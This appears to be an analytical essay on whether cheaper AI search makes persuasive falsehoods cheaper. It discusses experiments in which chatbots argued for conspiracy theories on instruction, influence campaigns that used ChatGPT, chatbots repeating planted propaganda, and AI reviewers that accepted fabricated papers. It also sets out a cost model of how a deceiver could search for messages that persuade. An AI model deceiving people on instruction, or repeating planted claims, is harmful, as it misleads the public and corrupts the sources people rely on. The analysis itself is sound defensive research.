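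Neither safeguard does much to stop someone determined to deceive. They can leave out the instruction about truthfulness, and if one model refuses, they can use another, since three of the four in this experiment complied. The safeguards are more useful to companies that want their own chatbots to be honest.

### What people would pass on

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The truth had a clear advantage on this measure. After participants heard the case against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. After they heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by only about 9 points, which narrowly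 missed statistical significance. Gemini produced no detectable increase.

Costello and colleagues report that, in conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguing against a theory shifted posts about three times as much as arguing for it. The effect on belief was nearly the same in both directions, so belief can't explain the gap. People may be reluctant to risk their reputation on a claim that could turn out to be false. If so, people whom a model talks out of a conspiracy theory will share their new view more than people whom it talks into one, which would increase H more than D. But nobody published anything, and people might be bolder on an anonymous account or among friends who already believe the theory.

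### One listener and one voice

All these experiments used people who had agreed to take part and stayed for the conversation. Those in the conspiracy experiments were also undecided. This made it fair to compare the two directions, but it excluded committed believers and firm sceptics. Their consent form warned that the information might be inaccurate, which may have made some of them more cautious than usual. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and people who used it often were harder to persuade. In ordinary life, people can also choose which systems they talk to, and a deceiver may find it harder to get someone's attention than to change their mind.

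There is also almost no evidence about how long the false beliefs last, because it would be unethical to leave participants deceived. Before participants left, Costello and colleagues told those who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the model had probably misled them, and had GPT-4o correct the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Corrections can therefore work very well, but these came immediately, from a model that had a transcript of everything the first model had said. Most people who are deceived don't get such prompt or complete corrections.

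Follow-up data exist only for honest persuasion. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had models argue against conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each attack. In each case, the conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. After the Trump study, participants who had talked to the debunking model were less likely to suspect a cover-up when a second attempt took place two months later. After the Kirk study, a similar follow-up about a church shooting found no effect on beliefs about that event, though general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

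The 7-point reduction is smaller than the 11 to 13 points in the first three experiments with older theories. A shortage of facts may be part of the reason, although the participants also differed, since these people already leaned towards the theories. Very little was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied more on urging caution and less on evidence. Someone inventing a story about the event would not have to wait for the facts. No one has tested how well a model can promote a conspiracy theory in the first days after an event, when the truth may be least persuasive.

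Finally, each participant heard only one side at a time. If two models debated each other, the honest one could point out what the other had invented or left out, and this might give the truth an advantage that doesn't show up in separate conversations. The corrections come closest to a debate, but the honest model always spoke last, and participants already knew that the first model had probably deceived them.

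## How much does cheaper search lower the price of a convincing falsehood?

If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, the side that can afford more or better messages has an advantage. Cheaper search could help a deceiver produce both. How much it helps depends on what share of the deceiver's spending goes to search, and on whether methods developed for mathematics also reduce the computation needed to produce persuasive text.

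Commercial providers usually charge by the token, so a method that generates 75 per cent fewer tokens cuts the generation bill by about the same share. If the price per token also halves, the bill falls to about an eighth of the original.

### How researchers make search cheaper

An ordinary tree search generates several candidates at every step, even when the next step is obvious. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) adds a check before each branching. The simplest version uses a language model to judge whether one proposed step needs alternatives. If not, the search accepts the step and continues from it. In the coat problem, calculating 25 per cent of 80 needs no alternatives, but deciding which price the tax applies to might.

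With a 32-billion-parameter model, this check removed about 80 per cent of the output tokens and changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. It works less well when the judge is weak. When an 8-billion-parameter model was used for every step, including the judging, tokens fell by 70 per cent on competition problems, but accuracy fell from 39 to 27 per cent, below the 34 per cent from a single pass without search. Another version of the check samples several next steps and branches if they disagree. In one test, it increased output tokens by 81 per cent.

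A second approach replaces the scorer with one that needs less computation. In Tree-of-Thoughts, the language model scores each candidate by writing an assessment, which takes many tokens. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors*, instead train a small predictor to score candidates from the model's internal activity. If the first candidate scores at least 0.7, the search accepts it and generates no others; otherwise it generates the full set. With sets of three, if the first candidate meets the threshold in 80 per cent of steps, the search generates an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 candidates per step.

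Gao and colleagues need 20 to 200 problems with known answers in each subject to train the predictor. A program builds a tree of attempts at each problem and checks the final answers. It then works backwards, giving each partial answer slightly less than the average score of the steps that follow it. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which rules out most commercial models. Its largest and smallest savings came from the same model on two sets of elementary word problems, so the saving on a new task is hard to predict.

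An expensive scorer can still lower the total cost of a search if it stops bad attempts early. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), the scorer reasons about each partial answer before rating it, and the search drops the lowest-rated quarter of the remaining attempts at each of four stages. If no attempt finishes early, 32 per cent remain after the last stage. The method saves money only if finishing the dropped attempts would have cost more than the scoring.

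Searches also waste tokens on duplicates. A model may write "3+4=7" on one branch and "4+3=7" on another, and an ordinary search extends both. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to group steps with the same meaning and treats each group as one candidate. On grade-school problems, this cut one kind of tree search from 2,470 tokens per problem to 880. With beam search on competition problems, it cut token use by only 2 per cent.

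Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) also merge duplicates in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, but their system first checks whether a tree search is necessary. It samples ten complete answers and takes a majority vote if most of them agree, starting a tree search only if they don't.

Running search branches in parallel mainly saves time. *Dynamic Parallel Tree Search for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that fits as many branches into a processor's memory as it can hold and stops extending those that look unpromising. The paper reports a two- to fourfold gain in efficiency, plotted as running time. In Gao and colleagues' comparison on grade-school problems, the same method generated only 13 per cent fewer tokens than ordinary tree search with one of the models. The method is therefore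 worth more to someone who rents processors by the hour than to someone who pays by the token.

Tran and colleagues' search method returns to partial answers it had passed over. This makes it safer to generate fewer candidates in each round, which saves tokens.

| Method | Test problems | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Branching only when needed (Li) | Grade-school and competition mathematics | 75–85% of tokens, model calls and running time |
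| Small predictor as scorer (Gao and colleagues) | Mathematics, science and logic | 26–75% of tokens |
| Merging duplicates (Wang and colleagues) | Grade-school mathematics | 64% of tokens in one kind of tree search |
| Searching only after disagreement (Lee and colleagues) | Grade-school mathematics and science | 69% of model calls |
| Parallel branches (Ding and colleagues) | Mathematics and code | 50–75% of running time |
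| Returning to passed-over answers (Tran and colleagues) | Four sets of mathematics problems | 37% and 49% of tokens, for two versions |

These savings do not add up. A search that already skips most branching has few duplicates left to merge.

### The comparison matters

These percentages all compare a new search with an older one, which was sometimes a poor choice to begin with. In Lee and colleagues' tests with Llama 3, a majority vote among ten plain samples solved 84.5 per cent of the grade-school problems. Two established tree searches solved 78.5 and 82.5 per cent, with more than ten times as many calls to the model. Lee and colleagues' own method solved 86 per cent with about 42 calls, which is fewer than the other tree searches used but about four times as many as the vote. A call in a tree search often writes only one step, so the difference in computation is smaller than the difference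 in calls.

Wang and colleagues' results are similar. Merging duplicates reduced their tree search to 880 tokens per problem. Best-of-N, the simplest method, used roughly as many (830) and was less than two percentage points behind in accuracy.

Tran and colleagues' methods use fewer tokens partly because they run a smaller search. Their beam search generated 32 candidates per round, while their own methods generated eight. They also tested a search with eight candidates that always extended the highest-scoring partial answers. With the Qwen model, this search used 48 per cent fewer tokens than the beam search and was half a percentage point less accurate. Allowing it to return to passed-over answers reduced tokens by another 12 per cent and raised accuracy by three points.

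A deceiver who already used best-of-N, the method Hackenburg and colleagues used, would save little from any of this, because best-of-N has no branches to skip and no partial answers to return to. The deceiver could still benefit from a cheaper scorer, from running candidates in parallel and from lower token prices.

### What a finished message costs

Suppose that one candidate in 20 meets a deceiver's standard, and that he has a scorer that recognises it. On average, he must generate 20 candidates to get one he can use. In general, if a share q of candidates meets the standard, the expected cost of a message that reaches a reader is

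total = (c + s) / q + d

where c is the cost of writing a candidate, s the cost of scoring it and d the cost of delivering the finished message. Let c be 1 unit, and ignore scoring for now. A 75 per cent saving reduces the cost of the search from 20 units to 5, but the effect on the total depends on delivery.

| Delivery cost | Total before the saving | Total after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
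| 0 | 20 | 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 100 | 120 | 105 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,005 | 1.5% |

Delivering a falsehood costs almost nothing when a chatbot is answering a user's question, but a lot when someone has to buy the reader's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, spent $199.74 on advertisements to get 55 people to talk to a persuasive political chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which only about $0.05 paid for running the model. A free model would have cut the cost by 1.4 per cent.

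Their chatbot did not search. Writing 12 candidates for every reply would have raised its running cost to about $0.60 per conversation, and a 75 per cent saving would have brought that down to $0.15. Whether such a search would be worth paying for depends on how much more persuasive it makes the chatbot. Chen and colleagues assume that 5 conversations in 100 produce a lasting change of mind, which gives a cost of $74 per person persuaded. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the relative gains from selection were about 32 per cent for open models and 6.4 per cent for leading commercial ones. The table below applies these gains to Chen and colleagues' figures.

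| | No search | 12 candidates at full price | 12 candidates with a 75% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per conversation | $3.68 | $4.23 | $3.78 |
| Cost per person persuaded, if search adds 32% | $74 | $64 | $57 |
| Cost per person persuaded, if search adds 6.4% | $74 | $80 | $71 |

With the larger gain, search is worth buying even at full price, but with the smaller one it is worth buying only after the saving, when it lowers the cost per person by about $3. These figures leave out the cost of scoring and assume that a gain in average opinion produces an equal gain in the number of people persuaded. The chatbot was also arguing for a policy, not a falsehood. Still, the figures show that expensive delivery makes a saving on search less important but a better message more valuable, so a persuader who pays a lot for attention has good reason to search even when searching is expensive.

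Scoring candidate messages may be a bigger obstacle than writing them. If a paid reader tests each candidate at a cost of 10 units, finding one good message costs 220 units before delivery. Cheaper writing reduces this only to 205. Replacing the reader with a model that costs 1 unit per candidate reduces it from 220 to 40, if the model predicts readers' reactions well enough.

A model that predicts persuasiveness first has to be trained. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes a system that predicts how persuasive a message will be to a particular user. Producing the training signal for one part of that system took about 1.4 billion tokens, and using more than three times as many improved the signal little. That is 1,400 tokens per message for an operation that sends a million messages, but 1.4 million per message for one that sends a thousand. Large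 operations therefore have an advantage over small ones, unless someone publishes a trained model that anyone can use.

### Searching harder instead

A deceiver can also spend the same amount and generate more candidates. If each candidate costs 75 per cent less, the money that bought 12 now buys 48. The expected gain then rises from 1.63 to 2.23 standard deviations, according to the bell-curve formula for selection with a perfect scorer. Another fourfold increase, to 192 candidates, adds only 0.50, and the next adds 0.43.

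If the gains in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments grew in the same proportion, the open models' gain would rise from 2.32 points to about 3.2, and the leading commercial models' gain from 0.63 points to a little over 0.8. Both estimates are probably too high because of over-optimization.

Sometimes extra search stops helping. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) measured how often a model could write a program that was both correct and faster than a reference version, with an automatic test to pick out the successes. The model succeeded 53 per cent of the time with one attempt, 89.5 per cent with four and 99.9 per cent with sixteen. Beyond sixteen attempts, there was almost nothing left to gain on those tasks, so any computation saved was better used on another task.

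A deceiver who needs only a good enough message is in a similar position and would use the saving to produce more messages. In the cost model, the same budget pays for four times as many messages if delivery is free. If delivery costs 100 units per message, a budget of 12,000 units pays for 114 messages instead of 100.

### Is finding a persuasive message a hard problem?

The cost model assumes that a known share of candidates will be good enough. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, asks how difficult it can be to find a persuasive message at all. In his model, a persuader has a list of facts and chooses which to reveal. The listener believes every fact revealed and updates by the rules of probability. The question is whether there is a set of facts R that raises the listener's belief in a claim E to at least p:

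P(E | R) ≥ p

Wojtowicz's theorem states that this problem is NP-complete. In computer science, this means that checking a proposed set of facts is quick, here taking one calculation of the listener's belief, but no known method finds a suitable set quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Trying every combination works for short lists, but 20 facts have over a million combinations and 40 have over a trillion. The persuader can't judge the facts one at a time, because each fact can change what the others imply.

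The published proof has a mistake. The proof is meant to show that a fast method for persuasion would also solve a known hard problem, choosing sets from a collection so that they cover every item without overlapping. One step wrongly assumes that if no item is common to all the sets, then no two of them overlap. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} are a counterexample, since no number is in all three but every pair shares one. The persuasion problems constructed in the proof are also easy, because no fact in them ever hurts the persuader's case, so he can reveal everything.

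The theorem is still true, and facts that can backfire provide a proof. Suppose a claim could be true in ten equally likely ways, and there are ten facts. Each fact refutes some of the listener's doubts but also rules out a different one of the ten ways. There is also one doubt that no fact can refute, and it is as likely as any one of the ten ways. If three facts refute all the other doubts, seven ways remain against one doubt, and the listener's belief is 87.5 per cent. If the persuader needs six facts, only four ways remain and the belief is 80 per cent. When the other doubts are serious enough that the persuader must refute them all, he has to find the smallest set of facts that does so. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete.

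Wojtowicz suggests that the result helps explain why law, advertising and politics have needed so much skilled labour, and why people accept arguments they would not have found themselves. It is much weaker evidence about what language models can do, because it concerns the hardest cases, and Wojtowicz points out that others are easy. For example, if each fact is a separate measurement and the claim is that the average is high, the persuader just reveals the highest measurements. Real persuaders also rarely need a guaranteed solution, and a model can often find a good argument without trying every combination of facts.

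The theorem gives little reason to expect a 75 per cent saving to help much. Someone who tries every combination can handle only two more facts with four times as much computation, because each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. The easy cases require little search anyway.

The two assumptions about the listener also limit how far the result applies to deception. First, the persuader can calculate exactly what the listener will believe, but with real readers, finding this out often takes the most work. Second, the listener accepts every fact, so a persuader who was free to lie could invent the evidence he needed and avoid the hard problem. The theorem therefore applies to misleading people by selecting and framing facts, but not to fabrication.

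### Do the savings carry over to persuasion?

None of the cheaper-search papers discussed above tests its method on persuasive text. They use problems with right answers, so researchers can check whether a cheaper search is still accurate. A cheaper search for persuasive messages would have to be tested on people to see whether the messages still persuade, and I know of no such test.

The methods would probably not carry over equally well. Running candidates in parallel doesn't depend on what they contain, so it should work as it does now. Merging duplicates would be riskier than it is in mathematics, because two ways of making the same argument may persuade to different degrees, and the search could lose the more persuasive one. A small predictor would need examples labelled by their effect on readers, which are much harder to collect than 200 mathematics problems with known answers.

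Some research on conversation does measure how much computation search takes. *Planning Like Human* (2024) describes a system for emotional support and tutoring that searches only on some turns. Choosing a reply takes three calls to a language model without search and up to 30 with it. But more search did not always mean more calls in total, because better replies sometimes ended the conversation sooner. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) reports tokens and response times for chatbots that ask for donations, and suggests that reply length affects response time more than prompt length does.

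The closest thing to a measured saving on persuasion comes from GDP-Zero, the system that searched for ways to ask for charitable donations. In *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) varied how many future conversations the system simulated before each reply. ChatGPT then compared GDP-Zero's replies with ones written without search.

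| Simulations per reply | Starting value of untried moves | Running time | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 18 seconds | 51% |
| 10 | 0 | 36 seconds | 51% |
| 20 | 0 | 75 seconds | 53% |
| 50 | 0 | 740 seconds | 59% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 36 seconds | 58% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 36 seconds | 53% |

The starting value affects how readily the search explores new moves. With it set to 0, the system needed about 40 times as much running time to go from 51 to 59 per cent. Raising it to 0.25 gave almost the same result in 95 per cent less time than the longest search. If the result is real, savings on persuasion can be as large as those on mathematics. But 0.25 was the best of several settings, the result varied by about three percentage points between runs, and raising the value further removed most of the gain. The same model also wrote the replies and judged them. Yu and colleagues had people rate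 conversations with the system, but did not test whether people found the faster search as persuasive as the slower one.

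## Is the cost of writing what limits deception today?

Someone who wants to spread a falsehood has to write it, get it in front of people, make it believable and keep platforms from removing it. Cheaper search-based reasoning directly lowers only the cost of writing.

The belief that the cost of writing matters is older than the warnings about search. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) describe other researchers' 2023 prediction that cheap text would let existing influence operations grow and would attract new participants, including firms that run propaganda campaigns for hire. Jones and Bergen also raise the opposite possibility, that language models change little because advertisers and governments already know how to persuade, or because messages from opposing sides cancel out.

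Some of this is out of date. In 2024 it was unclear whether a model could persuade better than a person, but Claude has since beaten paid persuaders in the quiz experiment. The prediction about cost assumes that writing used up a good part of an operation's budget. Campaigns that companies and researchers have exposed since then provide some evidence on this.

### Borrowed institutions and invented journalists

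OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns whose operators used ChatGPT. The company calls the Russian one Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines.

Dark Clark ran a supposed research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, under an invented leader, Mia Clark. Its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operators discussed wages, hiring and firing, and that the local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Much of what the centre published was these employees' own research, not AI text, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026)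 reports that the people running the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors.

So an operation with access to text that cost almost nothing still paid people to write. It apparently wanted an institution with real staff and research, which generated text could not provide. Some of its falsehoods were forged audio clips. In one, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to shut off water to La Paz, and the government publicly denied it. A script for a clip like that takes minutes to write by hand.

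In the Iranian campaign, at least seven invented journalists placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, but according to Antoniuk, these appeared to attract little attention. NPR reports that OpenAI found that placing stories in established media seemed to reach more people than using fake social media accounts. The comparison isn't controlled, because the stories and target countries differed. But a comment costs even less to write than an article, so the cost of writing can't explain why the comments did worse.

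OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few get more than a 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. Johnson links the high ratings to reaching mainstream audiences and provoking fact-checks and official denials, which are signs of attention but don't show how many people believed the stories. OpenAI also thought the Iranian campaign resembled the work of a commercial operator, which fits the prediction about propaganda for hire.

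Two years earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) had found that no operation significantly increased its audience by using the company's services. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said that AI helped with volume and translation but not with distribution, the main challenge (Michigan Public, 2024). Some operations have clearly found audiences since then, but largely through other people's outlets and reputations, so his explanation still holds.

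Another Russian operation hardly needed writers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. According to Cyber Security News, OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website linked to experts and found that 34 were copies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the institute used the names of real scholars, some of whom were dead and one of whom knew nothing about it. Copying was free long before language models existed, and the scholars' names gave the institute credibility.

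### Eleven stories about Zelenskyy

A better measurement of reach comes from a study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whose team followed 11 of these stories on the social network X for a year and a half.

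Each story contained a word that people had almost never used together with Zelenskyy's name. One claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery, and nobody can easily discuss that story without writing "Cartier". The team could therefore count messages without reading them all:

share = messages with "Zelenskyy" and the keyword / all messages with "Zelenskyy"

The share was close to zero before a story appeared. In the week afterwards it averaged about 8 per cent.

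The campaign's eleven stories in eighteen months were few enough for one person to write by hand. Getting people to repeat them was harder. The campaign used social media influencers, much as marketing companies do, to bring each story to communities that wanted to believe it, and ordinary users then passed it on.

The 8 per cent figure comes from a count of keywords, so it includes messages that mock or dispute the story. The team also studied stories that were already well documented, so the average may be too high for the campaign as a whole. Linvill argues that the operators want to change what people talk about, not necessarily what they think. If he is right, a more persuasive version of the Cartier story would help them little, although they might still want a version that more people would repeat.

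### Staying online

An operation that relies on fake accounts can lose them all at once. Jackson and Hendrix report that X recently took down a network of 200,000 fake accounts, which better text would not bring back. Losing access to a model matters less to an operation that has other assets. When OpenAI banned the accounts that promoted the Burke Institute, it noted that ChatGPT was only one element of the operation.

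Language models can also reduce the cost of distribution by making accounts cheaper to run. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several platforms. But current models can usually write this routine code in a single pass, so cheaper search would add little to the saving.

### Writing for chatbots

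Writing in volume makes more sense when the intended reader is a machine. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which posed as an American think tank. A marketing firm set it up for Israel's government. In just over a week, the institute published more than 100 unsigned reports, apparently so that search engines and AI assistants would draw on them. Few organisations could have written that much that fast without a language model. Orr Bueno does not measure whether the reports changed any assistant's answers.

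For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. About seven in ten of 128 relevant answers from each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. The rate would presumably be much lower on well-covered subjects. When nobody else has written about a subject, a propagandist's text has no competition, so an ordinary first draft may be enough to get its claims repeated.

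A single item can also be enough to deceive people. In October 2026, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked video that accused a Senate candidate in Texas of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* argues that a chatbot makes such claims more credible than any social media post could.

When an assistant delivers a falsehood, the deceiver doesn't have to win the reader's attention, so cheaper writing helps him most here. The effect on public opinion is uncertain. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says questions remain about whether they influence the public.

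### Research papers and reviewers' time

In research publishing, writing was a real limit. A paper in theoretical computer science used to need a long effort from somebody who understood the subject, and that effort kept the number of submissions down. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, written for the 2027 edition of one of the field's leading conferences, says that AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. It also gives figures for other conferences:

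| Conference | Earlier submissions | Submissions for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| STOC (theory) | About 800 in 2025 and in 2026 | 1,665 listed |
| SODA (algorithms) | – | 50% more than for 2026 |
| ITCS (theory) | – | 66% more than for 2026 |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 12,000 in 2025, 20,000 in 2026 | 60,000 |

The document doesn't make clear whether 800 is the figure for each year or for both together. It must be for each, because the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 in 2027 based on growth elsewhere. The figure of 1,665 comes from STOC's public list as it stood before a November deadline for an accompanying video. The conference treats papers without a video as withdrawn, so the number under review may be lower.

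None of this shows that the additional papers are wrong. The committee worries about volume, mediocre work and speakers who can't answer basic questions, but it also says that AI tools help people solve open problems. Correct papers take up reviewers' time too. If three of the 99 members of STOC's committee read each paper, each member would read about 24 papers when there are 800 submissions and about 50 when there are 1,665. Outside reviewers do some of this work, but their time is also limited.

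The conference responded by making submission more demanding in ways that AI does not undo. Each author may appear on at most five papers. Authors submit under their own names, and the organizers post every submission publicly, so a careless paper can harm its authors' reputations. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the work. Authors may use AI to help with the slides, but one of them must give the talk.

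STOC's *Author Video Instructions* tell reviewers that they need not watch the videos. Watching all 1,665 would take between 555 and 830 hours. But reviewers may still reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. The video therefore tests whether an author understands the paper rather than whether the paper is correct, since an author can explain a sound proof badly or sincerely give a clear explanation of one that contains a mistake.

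ICLR also limits submissions to 20 per author, and to one for anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. These limits work only if fake authors are hard to create. The Iranian operation needed only seven invented journalists to publish almost 100 articles, and an invented scientist would be little harder to create on paper. STOC makes it harder to invent an author by requiring one to appear on video.

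### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

Conference organizers have so many papers to review that they may be tempted to leave more of the work to language models. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested what could happen if no person took part in writing or reviewing. They had GPT-5 write AI research papers reporting experiments nobody had run. Three other models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed each paper and gave it an overall score. To decide which scores counted as acceptance, they had the same models review 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions whose outcomes were known.

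The AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of the fabricated papers, the highest rate among several sets of instructions to GPT-5. The reviewers often flagged a problem with a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance.

When Jiang and colleagues had reviewers look specifically for fabrication, the reviewers did barely better than chance. Rejecting every paper that a reviewer flags would therefore also reject many honest papers. The team recommends checking where results came from and keeping people involved.

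Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem either. Jiang and colleagues prove that a panel's average score becomes more stable as independent reviewers join, because their random errors cancel out. This helps only if the reviewers are right on average. Suppose their scores for a fabricated paper follow a bell curve with an average of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and acceptance requires a 6. One reviewer would accept the paper 69 per cent of the time, three who averaged their scores would accept it 81 per cent of the time, and ten would accept it 94 per cent of the time.

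The experiment provides little evidence about human reviewers, since none took part. The AI reviewers read each paper once and could not rerun anything, and all three models are now well behind the best available. A conference that asked for working code or original data would also be harder to fool.

### Has anyone used search to deceive?

The published accounts of these influence campaigns describe operators who used language models to draft articles, comments, forged documents and office reports. They do not describe any operator who had a model write many versions of a message, scored them and kept the best. This omission is weak evidence that nobody does it, because operators can score the versions on their own computers, where the company that supplies the model would not see it.

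The fabricated papers did not involve such a search either. GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers, and Jiang and colleagues did not use the review scores to improve the papers. At an acceptance rate of 82 per cent, a fabricator needs only about 1.2 papers on average for each acceptance, so he has almost no reason to search. If better reviewers reduced the rate to 2 per cent, he would need 50, and a limit of five submissions would leave him about a 10 per cent chance of getting any accepted. But he could still write hundreds of papers, test them privately on a similar AI reviewer and submit the five with the highest scores, and the cost of search would then matter to him.

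## Which falsehoods can automatic checks catch?

Someone who fabricates papers and tests them privately on an AI reviewer is searching for anything the reviewer will accept. The same search against a stricter check might find only true claims, or nothing at all. The strength of an automatic check therefore depends on which false claims can pass it.

### Formal proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking. In Lean, the most popular proof-checking system among mathematicians, an author writes a statement and its proof in a programming language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. The kernel does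 not process prose, so fluent writing cannot help a proof pass.

For the coat problem, Lean will accept a proof that 80 × 0.75 × 1.10 is 66, but no proof that it is 68. It will also accept a proof that 80 × 0.85 is 68, which is true but is the wrong calculation for the coat's price. Someone could still attach that proof to the claim that the coat costs $68.

The largest recent test of formal checking came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it came with no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

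A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, without anyone having to understand the argument. The formal statement, which number theorists had vetted, came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

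On the day of Alpöge's release, a human author's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis also appeared online. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

### Does the formal statement match the prose?

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a faulty version that doesn't exclude zero. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody could prove it, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

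A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If an author accidentally requires n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement is true because no number qualifies, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

An expert can spot such slips in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

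The formal statement may also cover less than the paper does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily assume so.

The company's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture has a similar gap. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

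Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a Lean proof may give no reason to trust the written proof that accompanies it. An AI system that translates prose into Lean can change the meaning until the code compiles. They report that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, because Lean has a valid proof of it. But the mismatch matters to readers who want to learn from the written argument or reuse a step of it.

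The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean wrongly accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about number sequences (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). An unrelated bug let the same proof pass a week-old version of an independent checker. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the report. Lean now comes with two checkers that have their own formal proofs of consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The main remaining risk is a fault in the software that compiles and runs them, and a single fault is unlikely to affect both because they use different programming languages.

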